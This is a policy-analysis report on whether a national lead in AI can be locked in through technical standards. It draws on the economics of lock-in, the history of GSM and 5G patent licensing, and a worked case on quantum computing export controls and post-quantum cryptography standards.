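# Whether an AI Lead Can Be Locked In Through Standards, Compared with Quantum Computing and Earlier Technologies

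## What a standards advantage is, and five questions for judging whether a lead can be locked in

A country leads in a technology when its companies can do things with it that nobody else can do yet. Leads usually shrink because others study what the leader has done and learn to do the same. A country locks in its lead if it prevents this or keeps profiting from the lead after others catch up. One of the oldest ways to do so is to make its own designs the standard, so that others have to build to them, license them or depend on them. A standards advantage is the lasting gain a leader gets this way.

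A locked-in lead in AI might mean that hospitals, banks and ministries across the world have built their work around one country's models and stay with them even when another country sells a model of the same quality. Or it might mean that no other country sells a model of that quality, because nobody else can get the means to make one. Either situation would bring the leading country money and give its government some say over what other countries do with AI.

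An AI lead may be harder to lock in through standards than a lead in telephones or railways was, because of what an AI model is. A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts its training data well, and further rounds of training shape how it responds to requests. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given date, takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. After training, running the model means using the finished weights to compute answers. A single answer takes very little computation by comparison, but a popular service has to compute answers for hundreds of millions of people. The chips and data centres used for training and running models are called compute.

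A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Some developers publish their weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model (open weights). Others keep the weights on their own machines and let people use the model over the internet. A hosted model is harder to copy, though a rival can still train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a practice called distillation. It is also not obvious what would keep users from switching. They mostly address a model in ordinary language, and instructions that work on one model will often work on another with modest changes, so switching models is much easier than changing a railway's gauge. However, few companies can make the chips needed for training, and being able to copy the weights does not reduce developers' dependence on those companies.

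People who say that AI "spreads fast" may mean that rivals quickly learn to make it (diffusion to producers) or that people and organisations quickly take it up (diffusion to users). A leader wants its product to reach users quickly, since that builds a following, but wants the know-how to reach rivals slowly. Evidence that a billion people use chatbots therefore does not show that rivals are catching up.

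### Standards, patents and the cost of leaving

A formal standard is a technical specification agreed by a recognised body. The two largest such bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The United States Studies Centre (USSC) at the University of Sydney reported in 2024 that their members represent about 97 percent of the world's population, and that their work made up about 85 percent of international product standards as of 2010. Many of these standards are mundane but very useful, such as those for the corner fittings of shipping containers or the thickness of bank cards. Countries send experts to technical committees, each run by one member country as its secretariat. The experts settle the text by consensus, which limits what any one country can push through. China is now the most active participant in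 the two bodies, which has alarmed Western governments, but USSC found that its rise mostly tracks its economic growth and innovation, and saw no sign yet that it had captured the bodies.

A de facto standard is a design that becomes the norm because most people use it, even though no standards body has adopted it. Microsoft's Windows became one in Japan, where the personal computer market had nine major standards in the 1980s, each with its own hardware and software. Windows spread in the mid-1990s, and all nine except Apple's Macintosh disappeared (Marukawa 2014, *Diminishing Returns to High-Tech Standards Wars*).

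A company can own part of a formal standard through patents. If the specification requires a method the company has patented, the patent is called standard-essential, and every firm that builds to the specification needs a licence. Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen (2000), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Strategic Technology Agreements and Market Structure*, define the essential rights in a mobile phone standard as those without which nobody can make a working product. Owners normally promise to license them on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, though lawyers dispute what that means. According to Bekkers, Bongard and Nuvolari (2011), the owner gains licensing revenue and something to trade when it needs a licence from another firm. They add that this gives firms a strategic motive to get their patents into a standard, whatever the technical merit.

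A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each user as more people use it. A switching cost is the money, time or risk involved in moving to another supplier or design. Lock-in occurs when users stay with their current supplier or design because the switching costs outweigh the benefits of a better one.

Electrical plugs show why network effects and switching costs should be considered separately. Plugs have a network effect, since a plug is useless without matching sockets. But an adapter costs very little, so Marukawa observes that nobody fights over plugs, and the world uses fourteen types. In Marukawa's formula, the intensity of a standards war rises with the switching cost multiplied by the expected size of the market, and it is zero where there is no network effect. Because the terms multiply, even a vast market gives a leader very little lock-in if there is no switching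 cost, so the size of the AI market alone doesn't show that a lead can be locked in.

### How an early start can settle the matter

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, showed how small early accidents can permanently decide which technology wins. In his model, users arrive one at a time, in random order, and each makes a permanent choice between technologies A and B. Half of them lean towards A and half towards B. Each user's benefit from a technology is their own liking for it plus an amount that grows with the number of people who have already chosen it.

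The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Users who prefer B initially get a value of 10 from B and 8 from A, and each technology's value rises by 1 for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even these users choose A. From then on everyone does, and A's lead keeps growing. Before either technology has a large enough lead to lock in the market, the gap between them rises and falls at random. One of them eventually gets that lead, but nobody can tell beforehand which. If adoption made a technology less valuable instead, as when hydroelectric power runs out of good dam sites, users would move back to the alternative and the two would share the market.

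The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), adds that the winner need not be the better technology and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge it. Technology companies treated the idea as advice. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* page quotes Eric Schmidt, then chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

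The famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1860s and 1870s, when the inventor Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the type bars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 machines with the layout, too few to entrench it, and rival machines that could not jam were coming onto the market. But when touch typing arrived, teachers taught it on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought the machines that typists knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By the mid-1890s QWERTY was more or less established as the standard.

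David named three conditions for this. The parts of the system have to fit each other (here, the typist's memory and the machine), the system has to get cheaper per user as it spreads, and some of the investment has to be hard to undo. He also noticed that retraining typists was getting more expensive while refitting machines was getting cheaper, so the machines were changed to suit the typists. Retellings often omit this asymmetry. For any system of this kind, it helps to ask which part is expensive to change, because the rest will adapt to it.

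### The reply from Liebowitz and Margolis

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis have long disputed this. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they reexamined the typing experiments and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. David had relied on US Navy trials in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis found those trials dubious and preferred ergonomic studies in which Dvorak's advantage was two to six percent. Puffert cites a later estimate of about ten percent by the ergonomist Donald Norman. At either figure, retraining would hardly be worth the cost, and Puffert concedes this point.

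Liebowitz and Margolis's wider argument is about Arthur's assumptions that nobody owns the technologies and nobody plans ahead. Suppose A starts at 10 and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user picks A, and so does every later user, although B would have been worth more to everyone once thirty people had adopted it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B would foresee this, sell below cost to early users and recover the money later. Their encyclopedia entry, also titled *Path Dependence* (1998), separates three cases, in which a past choice persists harmlessly, turns out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen, or is a mistake that people could feasibly have avoided or corrected. They accept that the first two are common, but say that evidence of the third is lacking in private markets. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, whose conclusion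 is reproduced in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), looked for lasting lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found no examples.

Puffert's best counterexample is the small British coal wagon of the nineteenth century, which stayed in service until the middle of the twentieth, although modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 percent. The collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and the savings would come only once most of the fleet had been replaced. It took nationalisation to end their use. The case supports a narrower claim than the one people usually draw from QWERTY, which is that a bad standard can survive for a long time where many separate owners would have to change together and nobody can make them.

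Much of this debate matters little to a government with a lead to protect. Liebowitz and Margolis ask whether society ends up with the wrong product, but the government cares about who collects the money, and a standard that is only as good as its rivals can still earn its owner a lot. Their argument is still a reason not to be complacent. AI models have wealthy owners who can price below cost for years if they think the eventual gain is worth it, so a leader that falls clearly behind on quality should not count on its installed base to protect it.

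How large a gap in market share puts a product clearly behind depends almost entirely on the strength of the network effect. In an invented example, two products of equal quality have 70 and 30 percent of users, and a product's value to a user is its quality plus a fixed amount for each percentage point of share. If each point adds 0.5, the larger product's 40 extra points are worth 20, so the smaller product's quality must be 20 higher to draw level. If each point adds 0.05, its quality must be only 2 higher. The market shares are the same in both cases, so they can't show how strong the network effect is.

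A switching cost equivalent to 5 points raises the hurdles to 25 and 7, so in the weak-network case it provides most of the leader's protection. But if a user is confident that everyone else is about to leave, they expect the market shares to reverse, and the 20 points then favour the challenger. David made a similar point about typewriters, that a system may win merely because buyers expect it to.

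### What a standard is worth to its owner: mobile telephony

The QWERTY layout has lasted for well over a century, but it did not preserve anyone's lead, because the main makers of rival typewriters offered it as an option between 1895 and 1905, at little cost to themselves. To profit from a standard, its owner must control something that imitators need and can get only from the owner.

Mobile telephony is the clearest case in which the owners had it. In 1982 the telecommunications administrations of 26 European countries decided to create a common digital standard, GSM, and the first network opened in Germany in June 1992. The United States let its operators choose among several technologies. Japan adopted a national standard, PDC, and held seminars across Asia to promote it, but no operator outside Japan adopted it. Buyers elsewhere could see which network would be the largest. By 2002,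 by Marukawa's figures, operators in 174 countries and regions had adopted GSM, and it had 809 million subscribers, 75 percent of all users of second-generation phones.

This badly hurt Japanese manufacturers, which were three of the world's top five handset makers in 1990. By 2004 the largest Japanese maker had 2.3 percent of the market, while Nokia of Finland, which had helped to write GSM, had 32.4 percent. Japanese firms built GSM phones and tried to sell them in Europe and China, but outsiders had to pay patent fees of 6 to 10 percent of the price of each handset. They were also slower, because much of the working detail was hard to get from outside, even though the specification was public, and the insiders kept upgrading it. Being slower may have mattered as much as the fees, and counting patents would not measure that disadvantage.

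In the fifth generation, 5G, the patent money is still there and more countries share it. LexisNexis (2026) puts the licensing market at about $15 billion a year. Huawei of China, Qualcomm of the United States, Samsung of South Korea and Ericsson of Sweden lead the ranking of patent owners, and the top fifty include fourteen companies from China, nine each from Japan and the United States, and seven from Europe. A high place in the ranking does not translate directly into income. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung, and Ericsson Leading Patent Race* (2026) gives these figures for 2024, which cover each company's patent licensing as a whole:

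| Company | Licensing revenue | Share of company revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm | about $5.6 billion | 14% |
| Nokia | about $2.3 billion | 10% |
| Ericsson | about $1.6 billion | 6% |
| Huawei | about $0.6 billion | 0.5% |

Huawei has the most 5G patents, but over the years it has paid nearly three times as much in royalties as it has collected. For Qualcomm, a standards advantage is a business in itself. Its *FY2026 3rd Quarter Earnings Release* (2026) reports that licensing brought in $1.278 billion in the quarter to June 2026, and that 69 percent of this was profit before tax, compared with 26 percent of revenue in its much larger chip business.

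Influence is harder to measure than income, and people make larger claims about it. In *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026), a collection by Gorman, Kamath and colleagues, Shotaro Nagino treats the adoption of polar codes as a warning. Polar codes are a method of correcting transmission errors, and Huawei holds close to two-thirds of the patents on them. 3GPP, the body that writes mobile standards, adopted them in 2016. Nagino says this let Huawei undercut its competitors while charging them fees. That seems overstated, since Huawei paid more in royalties than it received, and polar codes are a small part of a standard to which dozens of firms contributed. His account of what happened next is more informative. The United States restricted federal purchases from Huawei in 2019, and Japan and European states later imposed bans. Huawei's equipment lost those markets even though its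 patents stayed in the standard. Other contributors to the collection think the same contest is beginning in quantum communication.

Marukawa argued in 2014 that victories of this kind were becoming less valuable. A first-generation phone worked on only one network, so a user who changed networks had to buy a new handset and even take a new number. As chips improved, one phone could handle several standards, and switching came to cost almost nothing. Countries that had learned from GSM, above all China, were investing in their own standards just as the benefits were shrinking. The 5G figures only partly support his argument. Qualcomm can still charge for its patents however easily users switch, because every phone needs the licence. But the larger benefit of a standard, its influence over whose phones people buy, has weakened.

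### Five questions

This set of five questions is original to this report, though it draws on the economics above. There is no formula for adding up the answers.

1. **Do users need a common design, and is it costly to leave?** Both halves have to hold. Plugs pass the first and fail the second. AI is a general-purpose technology, one that like electricity keeps improving and finds uses across most of the economy, so the answer may well differ between a person with a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its back office around one supplier.

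2. **Does production depend on a chokepoint?** A chokepoint is an input that a technology needs and that few suppliers can provide. A leader that controls one can keep its lead with no standard at all, for as long as rivals find no substitute.

3. **Can rivals copy the capability without the leader's help?** The makers who were shut out of GSM's inner circle knew perfectly well how to build a phone. What they lacked was a cheap licence and the undocumented detail. If a follower can get to the same capability from published research, open weights or distillation, it may need neither.

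4. **Does the lead outlast the time users take to settle on a supplier?** This compares two lengths of time. One is the lag, the time a follower takes to reach a level that the leader has already shown. The other is how long buyers take to commit themselves. Typists and offices settled on QWERTY within about ten years of the arrival of touch typing, and GSM took ten years from its first network to reach three-quarters of the market. A leader who is a few months ahead in a market that takes years to settle will have company before most customers have made up their minds.

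5. **Can the leader deny access without driving users to rivals?** Income needs only customers, but influence over other governments needs a credible threat to cut them off. The threat is strongest when there is nowhere else to go. When there is somewhere else, carrying it out makes a present of the customers to a competitor, which is the usual objection to export bans, and even making it gives them a reason to start looking.

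The answers depend on one another. If rivals cannot copy the capability and the leader holds a chokepoint, users' ability to switch hardly matters because they have nothing to switch to. If rivals can soon copy it, only users' reluctance to switch protects the lead, and the strength of that reluctance determines whether a rival must be better by 20 or by 2.

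## A worked case, quantum computing

People often describe quantum computing as a prize for whoever gets there first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, makes a strong version of this claim in *Vying for Quantum Supremacy* (2025). It assumes that China is working on a quantum computer that can break today's encryption and is hiding its progress, and it warns that "whoever gets there first could lock in irreversible strategic superiority."

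Quantum computing could give a country two separate advantages. The country could be the only one with a codebreaking machine, or it could write the encryption standards that others adopt to protect against such machines. Different countries could hold these advantages, and the second weakens the first, because the more widely the standards are adopted, the less a codebreaking machine can decrypt.

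### What a quantum computer does and what it needs

An ordinary computer works on bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer works on qubits, which may be single atoms, particles of light or tiny superconducting circuits. A qubit can be in a combination of 0 and 1, called a superposition, until somebody measures it and gets one or the other. Because a measurement gives only one result, trying every answer at once, as popular accounts often describe it, would be useless on its own. A useful quantum calculation also makes wrong answers cancel out, as overlapping waves can, and right ones reinforce each other. Researchers know how to do this for some problems, but not for most.

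Factoring large numbers is one of the problems quantum computers can solve, and much of the internet's security depends on that problem being hard. In public-key encryption, each user publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key private to decrypt it. Browsers and banks use public-key methods mainly to agree on a shared secret key (key establishment) and to prove who sent something (digital signatures). In RSA, the best-known method, the published key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key.

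Factoring 15 shows how a quantum computer would find a number's factors. Dividing successive powers of a starting number, here 7, by 15 leaves remainders of 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the same four repeat, so the cycle has length 4. Halfway through the cycle the remainder is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and some starting numbers fail, but the hard part is always finding the length of the cycle. For a typical RSA key, which is about 617 digits long, no ordinary computer could find the cycle length in any useful time. The mathematician Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could. A similar method breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, the main alternative to RSA.

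The difficulty is building a big enough machine. Heat, vibration and stray electromagnetic fields disturb qubits, so they make errors far more often than ordinary bits. Engineers can combine many physical qubits into one more reliable "logical" qubit, but this multiplies the number they need. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take just under a million physical qubits and less than a week. In 2019 he had estimated 20 million qubits.

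The Commission found no consensus on which kind of qubit will win, and much of the equipment is still custom-made. Superconducting qubits need refrigerators that keep them within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero, electronics that send them precisely timed pulses, and amplifiers for very faint signals. Machines that use trapped atoms or light depend more on lasers and optics.

### Export controls on quantum computers

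The United States introduced controls on this equipment in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) defines a controlled quantum computer by two numbers, which are how many working physical qubits it can control and connect, and how often it gets a basic two-qubit operation wrong. (The operation is the controlled-NOT, which flips one qubit if another is 1.) As first published, the rule requires a licence to export the following machines:

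| Physical qubits | Controlled if the average error is at or below |
|---|---|
| 34 to 99 | 0.01% |
| 100 to 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 to 349 | 0.2% |
| 350 to 499 | 0.3% |
| 500 to 699 | 0.4% |
| 700 to 1,099 | 0.5% |
| 1,100 to 1,999 | 0.6% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate |

The error limit rises with the number of qubits because a larger machine can tolerate more errors and still correct them. A machine with 256 qubits, for example, needs a licence only if its error rate is 0.2 percent or less. Even the bottom row of the table starts at about 1/500 of the qubits Gidney estimates are needed to break RSA, so the rule covers machines long before they threaten encryption. It excludes quantum annealers, a different design mostly used for optimisation problems.

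The controls on components may matter more, since a country that can't buy a quantum computer may try to build one. They cover refrigerators that provide at least 600 milliwatts of cooling at 0.1 degrees above absolute zero or colder for more than 48 hours. They also cover equipment for testing qubit chips at very low temperatures, and silicon and germanium enriched in the isotopes that disturb qubits least. *Qualms About Quantum*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also lists chips designed to work at 4.5 degrees above absolute zero or below, and certain signal amplifiers, which improve processors that have to run very cold. The Bureau based the refrigerator threshold on the models then on sale. Basic researchers tend to buy the weakest models and developers of larger computers the strongest, though the Bureau concedes that the distinction is not clear-cut.

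Exporters need a licence for every destination. The Bureau will normally approve sales to close allies and refuse sales to countries it regards as security risks, including China and Russia. It exempts countries that adopt equivalent controls, which makes it harder for a Chinese buyer to get the same refrigerator elsewhere. *Entangled Interests in Quantum Technology* (Gorman and Pugh, 2026) reports that Japan also requires licences for quantum computers whatever the destination. In 2025 the United States also put eight companies connected to China's quantum industry on its trade blacklist.

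The rule is looser about people than about equipment. US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, but the Bureau issued a general licence that lets laboratories and companies share quantum technology with researchers from China and other restricted countries. Zhang (2024) notes in *US Puts Export Controls on Quantum Computers* that employers have to disclose when they do so. Researchers can then take what they learn home without shipping any equipment. The US government has since become more worried about this, and the FBI is to expand a team that protects quantum research from foreign espionage, according to Quantum Computing Report (2026).

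### What a codebreaking lead is worth

The defence against a codebreaking machine is post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that run on ordinary computers but are designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. Once a target has switched to it, the machine can no longer read the target's new messages. Old messages are still at risk, because a spy agency can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when it has a machine. This practice is known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and the Commission says China is already doing it.

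In an invented example, country A has a quantum computer that can break the old encryption in 2035, and country B has one in 2038. Both spy on a foreign ministry that stopped using that encryption at the end of 2030. A can't read anything the ministry has sent since then, but it can read what it recorded earlier, and some of that will still matter. A cable from 2029 that was supposed to stay secret for 25 years is exposed for the last 19 of them. In 2038 B can read its own recordings too, so A's advantage over B lasts three years, although the ministry can't make the exposed cables secret again. If no cable needs to stay secret for more than 25 years, the recordings are worthless by 2056. A country that has the machine but never recorded the ministry's traffic can't read any of these cables.

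The US government is trying to shorten the period in which its own messages are exposed. President Trump signed two executive orders on quantum technology on 22 June 2026 (Skadden, 2026). The one on encryption, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), directs federal agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It makes sense to do key establishment first, since messages recorded today are already at risk, whereas forging a signature is mostly useful only while people still rely on the old method.

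The best argument for the Commission's view is that most of the world will switch late. The deadlines apply to important federal systems, while power companies and hospitals get help with planning but no deadline. Switching is also expensive. South China Morning Post's *China ‘poised to lead’ creation of quantum-proof telecoms security protocol* (2024) cites a White House estimate of about $7.1 billion for the US transition between 2025 and 2035. A country that kept its quantum computer secret could spend years reading the messages of those who hadn't switched. That might even decide a war, which would have lasting effects.

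That is a serious advantage, but it shrinks every time a target upgrades its encryption, and the targets have had plenty of warning. The loss of the recorded secrets is permanent, but the leader stays ahead of its rivals only until they have their own quantum computer or the useful recordings run out.

### How the United States came to write the standards

Most Western countries have chosen post-quantum standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, but NIST didn't design the algorithms by itself. In 2016 it invited cryptographers from anywhere in the world to submit designs, and it accepted 69 for the first round. The entrants and other researchers then spent years trying to break them. NIST's *Intellectual Property Statements / Agreements / Disclosures* required entrants to make their algorithms and code freely available for review worldwide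 during this period. In 2022 a researcher broke one finalist, a signature scheme called Rainbow, in a weekend on a laptop. In August 2024 NIST published three final standards: ML-KEM for key establishment, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.

Europeans did much of the design work, and researchers in China took part. Yuchen Wang's *PQC in China and the development of PQC in Tongsuo* lists Jintai Ding of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University as a co-inventor of both ML-KEM and the unsuccessful Rainbow. A team mostly from the Chinese Academy of Sciences had another design reach the second round. Running an open competition let the United States issue standards under its own name based on the best work of other countries' cryptographers.

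The United States earns much less from this than the owners of GSM earned from their patents. NIST obtained licences for patents that might have covered ML-KEM, so that anyone can use the standard free of charge. The country instead gains influence over which methods count as secure and when the old ones must be replaced. The June 2026 order uses this influence by calling for a rule that would require federal contractors to comply with NIST's standards by the end of 2030, and by directing the Secretary of State to encourage other governments and foreign industry groups to adopt NIST's algorithms. An article on longform.social reports that Britain, the European Union and Australia have already aligned with the three standards, with deadlines between 2030 and 2035.

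AI has made it less certain that the new methods will last. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate for an additional signature standard. Researchers in Finland and China then used Chinese AI models to find 63 weaknesses in technologies meant to protect information against future computers, and rated 25 of them critical, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026). The US government has responded by urging people to switch to the new methods sooner, and Caixin's *美政府吁加快部署抗量子密码技术以对抗AI 八家科技公司表态支持* (2026) reports that eight technology companies support the call. If someone finds a serious flaw in one of NIST's standards, its users will want a replacement based on different mathematics, and any country that has one ready would have a chance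 to supply it.

### China's alternative

China is writing its own standards. Its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards launched a programme on 5 February 2025, and Guilin Wang (2025) posted the announcement to NIST's mailing list the next day. The programme looks much like NIST's. The Institute's *Introduction to Next-generation Commercial Cryptographic Algorithms Program (NGCC)* (2026) describes a worldwide call for designs, several rounds of evaluation and a public review. Designers could submit public-key and hashing algorithms from October 2025 until the end of April 2026, then had two months to revise them. The Institute keeps the right to modify the winners. In March 2026, The Quantum Insider's *China Expects Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards Within Three Years* relayed a Reuters report that finance and energy would probably adopt the standards first.

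The Chinese designs may differ in substance. ML-KEM rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To break it, an attacker has to work out secret numbers from a large set of equations that are all slightly wrong. ML-KEM saves space by generating the equations from a repeating algebraic pattern. Wang Xiaoyun, a leading cryptographer at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the pattern weakens security somewhat and favours "structureless" lattices, which do without it but need more data and computation. FrodoKEM, an existing design without the pattern, has a public key about 13 times as long as ML-KEM's at a comparable level of security. Avoiding the pattern is a precaution, since nobody has shown that the pattern helps an attacker enough to matter.

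China already has its own algorithms for today's encryption. The main ones became Chinese industry standards in 2012, and ISO and IEC added them to their international standards between 2018 and 2021. Foreign companies that sell to Chinese banks can add them to their products alongside NIST's. A second post-quantum standard would likewise require extra software and testing, but this would cost much less than a second telephone network. State-backed groups are already preparing the software. ChinaTechNews' *China Counterattacks Western Quantum Threats With New Open-Source Cryptography Engine* (2026) describes PQMagic, an open-source project that Shanghai Jiao Tong University and a consortium led by China Telecom set up in August 2026.

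Pride, industrial policy and distrust each explain some of this. The Quantum Insider's *China Launches Its Own Quantum-Resistant Encryption Standards, Bypassing US Efforts* cites experts interviewed by New Scientist who thought that China wanted to be self-reliant and feared American back doors.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

Such fears have a basis. Cook (2026) recalls in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) put a back door into Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST had standardised. Many people suspected that the agency had done the same to NIST's elliptic curves, which help secure much of the web.

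A standard procedure scrambles a number called a seed and uses the output to set some of each curve's parameters, so nobody can simply pick a weak curve and work backwards to its seed. But the NSA supplied the seeds for the curves NIST published in 2000 without explaining where they came from. If the agency knew of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried seed after seed until it hit one. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to do this that relied on having about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds to choose from.

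The question was settled in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that somebody made the seeds by feeding the current time into an ordinary random number generator and using its output. An NSA employee had remembered making them from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise, so people had spent years trying to work out the joke's wording. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the finding by writing his own version of the program. The timestamp behind P-256, the most widely used curve, is 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997.

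This rules out the method that Bernstein and Lange described. 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2<sup>26</sup>. Valsorda generously allows the NSA 16 candidate curves for each second, which makes about 2<sup>30</sup> possibilities. That is about a trillionth of 2<sup>70</sup>, and too few to search for a rare weak curve. He now recommends NIST's curves over Bernstein's rival design, "just in time for them to be retired" in favour of post-quantum methods.

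The doubts about the curves lasted 26 years. They helped keep a competing design popular but did not stop the curves from becoming a standard for much of the world, so a leader's standard can evidently spread without everyone's trust. The answer came more than a year after China launched its programme, and it does not excuse Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST's open competition is a better response to distrust than any such discovery, because outsiders could test the algorithms before anybody had to rely on them.

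### Standards for machines that hardly exist yet

Quantum computing also has a standards committee, although few people have a quantum computer. ISO and IEC set up Joint Technical Committee 3 in 2024 to cover quantum computing, communication and sensing. A working group on quantum computing already existed, with a Chinese chair. *The Biden Administration Overreacts Responding to China’s Role in Setting Standards* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, reports that the US government bypassed its own national standards body to persuade Britain, South Korea, Australia and others to back a new committee. ITIF says that American participants had seen nothing wrong with the Chinese chair's behaviour.

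If the aim was to keep China at a distance, it has not worked very well. The British ran the committee's first secretariat and a South Korean professor chairs it, but it held its fifth plenary in the Chinese city of Jinan in May 2026. SESEC's *Fifth IEC/ISO JTC 3 Quantum Standards Meeting Convenes in China* (2026) counts nearly 240 experts and delegates from 21 countries and regions. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European organisations, takes the meeting as a sign that China is becoming a key player. However, hosting a meeting doesn't give a country control over the text, and the committee works by consensus. The Quantum Insider's *China Forms Quantum Standards Committee to Coordinate Industry Development* reports that China has also set up a national committee on quantum standards.

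Gorman and Pugh want the United States, Europe and Japan to act together while most quantum technology is still at a pre-competitive stage. They think Western governments learned from 5G how much standards matter, and that countries that build up and protect their quantum industries now will see their designs become the norm later. Most of their proposals concern joint research, defence purchases, investment screening and supply chains rather than standards committees, and they hope these measures will create de facto standards.

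ITIF objects that standards written this early may restrict a technology before anyone knows how people will use it. Standards are usually meant to make different companies' products work together, but IBM's quantum service may never need to work with Amazon's. Standards meetings also take up the time of scarce experts. ITIF cites an estimate that an engineer who works on international standards can cost a company up to $300,000 a year. ITIF does see a use for common definitions and ways of measuring performance, since having several definitions of a "real" quantum computer would help nobody.

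ITIF is more convincing on hardware. GSM's designers set their standard for an industry that already knew what a mobile phone was for, but nobody knows yet whether superconducting circuits, atoms or light will make the best quantum computer. A government that chose one of them today might lock itself in to an inferior design. Gorman and Pugh are more convincing on supply chains, where the allies can do something useful whichever design proves best. The case for early standards is also stronger for quantum communication, which uses particles of light to exchange encryption keys in a way that reveals eavesdropping. The equipment already exists, and the devices at each end have to work together. But the Commission itself judges that China leads in quantum communication, so an early standard might well be Chinese.

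### The five questions applied

**Do users need a common design, and is it costly to leave?** For quantum computers, the answer so far is no. Encryption does need one, because both ends of a conversation have to use the same method, and changing that method is expensive, as the $7.1 billion estimate shows. The next change should be cheaper. The June 2026 order calls for guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", an inventory that lets software check which encryption methods a product uses. An organisation that knows where all its encryption is can replace it much more easily, including with somebody else's method.

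**Does production depend on a chokepoint?** It does to some extent, because the refrigerators, amplifiers and purified materials are hard to make, but no single country controls them all. Gorman and Pugh cite two studies of NATO's supply chains for quantum computers and sensors, which found moderate or high risks at 28 of 49 points. Export controls also give China a reason to make the parts itself. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Solicits Bids for Major Quantum Hardware Initiative to Accelerate Tech Autonomy* (2026) describes a state programme to do that. A ban on the coldest refrigerators also does little to stop China from building machines that work with light, such as Jiuzhang 4.0, which Chinese researchers unveiled in May 2026.

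**Can rivals copy the capability without the leader's help?** Rivals can copy the encryption standards completely, since NIST publishes them. Quantum computers are much harder to copy, although the physics is public and China has machines of its own. *China’s homegrown Origin Wukong’ superconducting quantum computer develops dual capabilities* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-owned Global Times, reports that one Chinese series has completed more than a million tasks for users around the world. That figure measures use, not how good the machines are. The Commission warns that outsiders often can't verify Chinese results.

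In encryption, the lead will probably outlast the time users outside China take to settle on a supplier. NIST published its standards in August 2024. If China's arrive in early 2029, they will be more than four years behind, and organisations with a 2030 deadline will already have done most of the work of switching to new encryption. Nobody can make a comparable judgement about quantum computers, because China keeps most of its research secret and few customers have yet committed to any design.

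**Can the leader deny access without driving users to rivals?** The United States can refuse to sell refrigerators used in quantum computing, but this encourages China to build its own. It can't threaten to cut off access to its encryption standards, because it can't withdraw a published algorithm from anyone.

A quantum computer is therefore easier to control than an AI model whose weights somebody can copy. It is more like specialised AI chips, which the United States also restricts. But neither the lead in quantum hardware nor the lead in encryption standards is locked in. Export controls may slow China down, but it is building its own hardware. The encryption standards are likely to hold in the countries that have already chosen them, because they are free and people have been able to try to break them in public, but China, which trusts them least, is planning to do without them.

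## What history shows about technology leads that were held or lost

Quantum computing is too young to show how long a lead lasts once other countries try to end it, so this section looks at six cases from older technologies. In each, a government or company tried to keep a technology, or the means of making it, from others.

| Technology | What the leader controlled | Who controlled it, and when | What happened |
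|---|---|---|---|
| Textile and other machinery | Emigration of skilled workers, exports of machines | Britain, 1695 to 1843 | Copies were running in Germany by 1784 and in the United States by 1790 |
| Strong encryption | Exports of software and devices | United States, until 2000 | Equivalent software spread worldwide during the 1990s |
| Jet engines | Manufacturing know-how and exports | A few Western companies and their governments, since the 1940s | The Soviet Union copied an early engine in about two years, but China has spent decades on modern ones |
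| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | The machines that print the finest chips | ASML and the Dutch government, since 2019 | Nobody else sells one |
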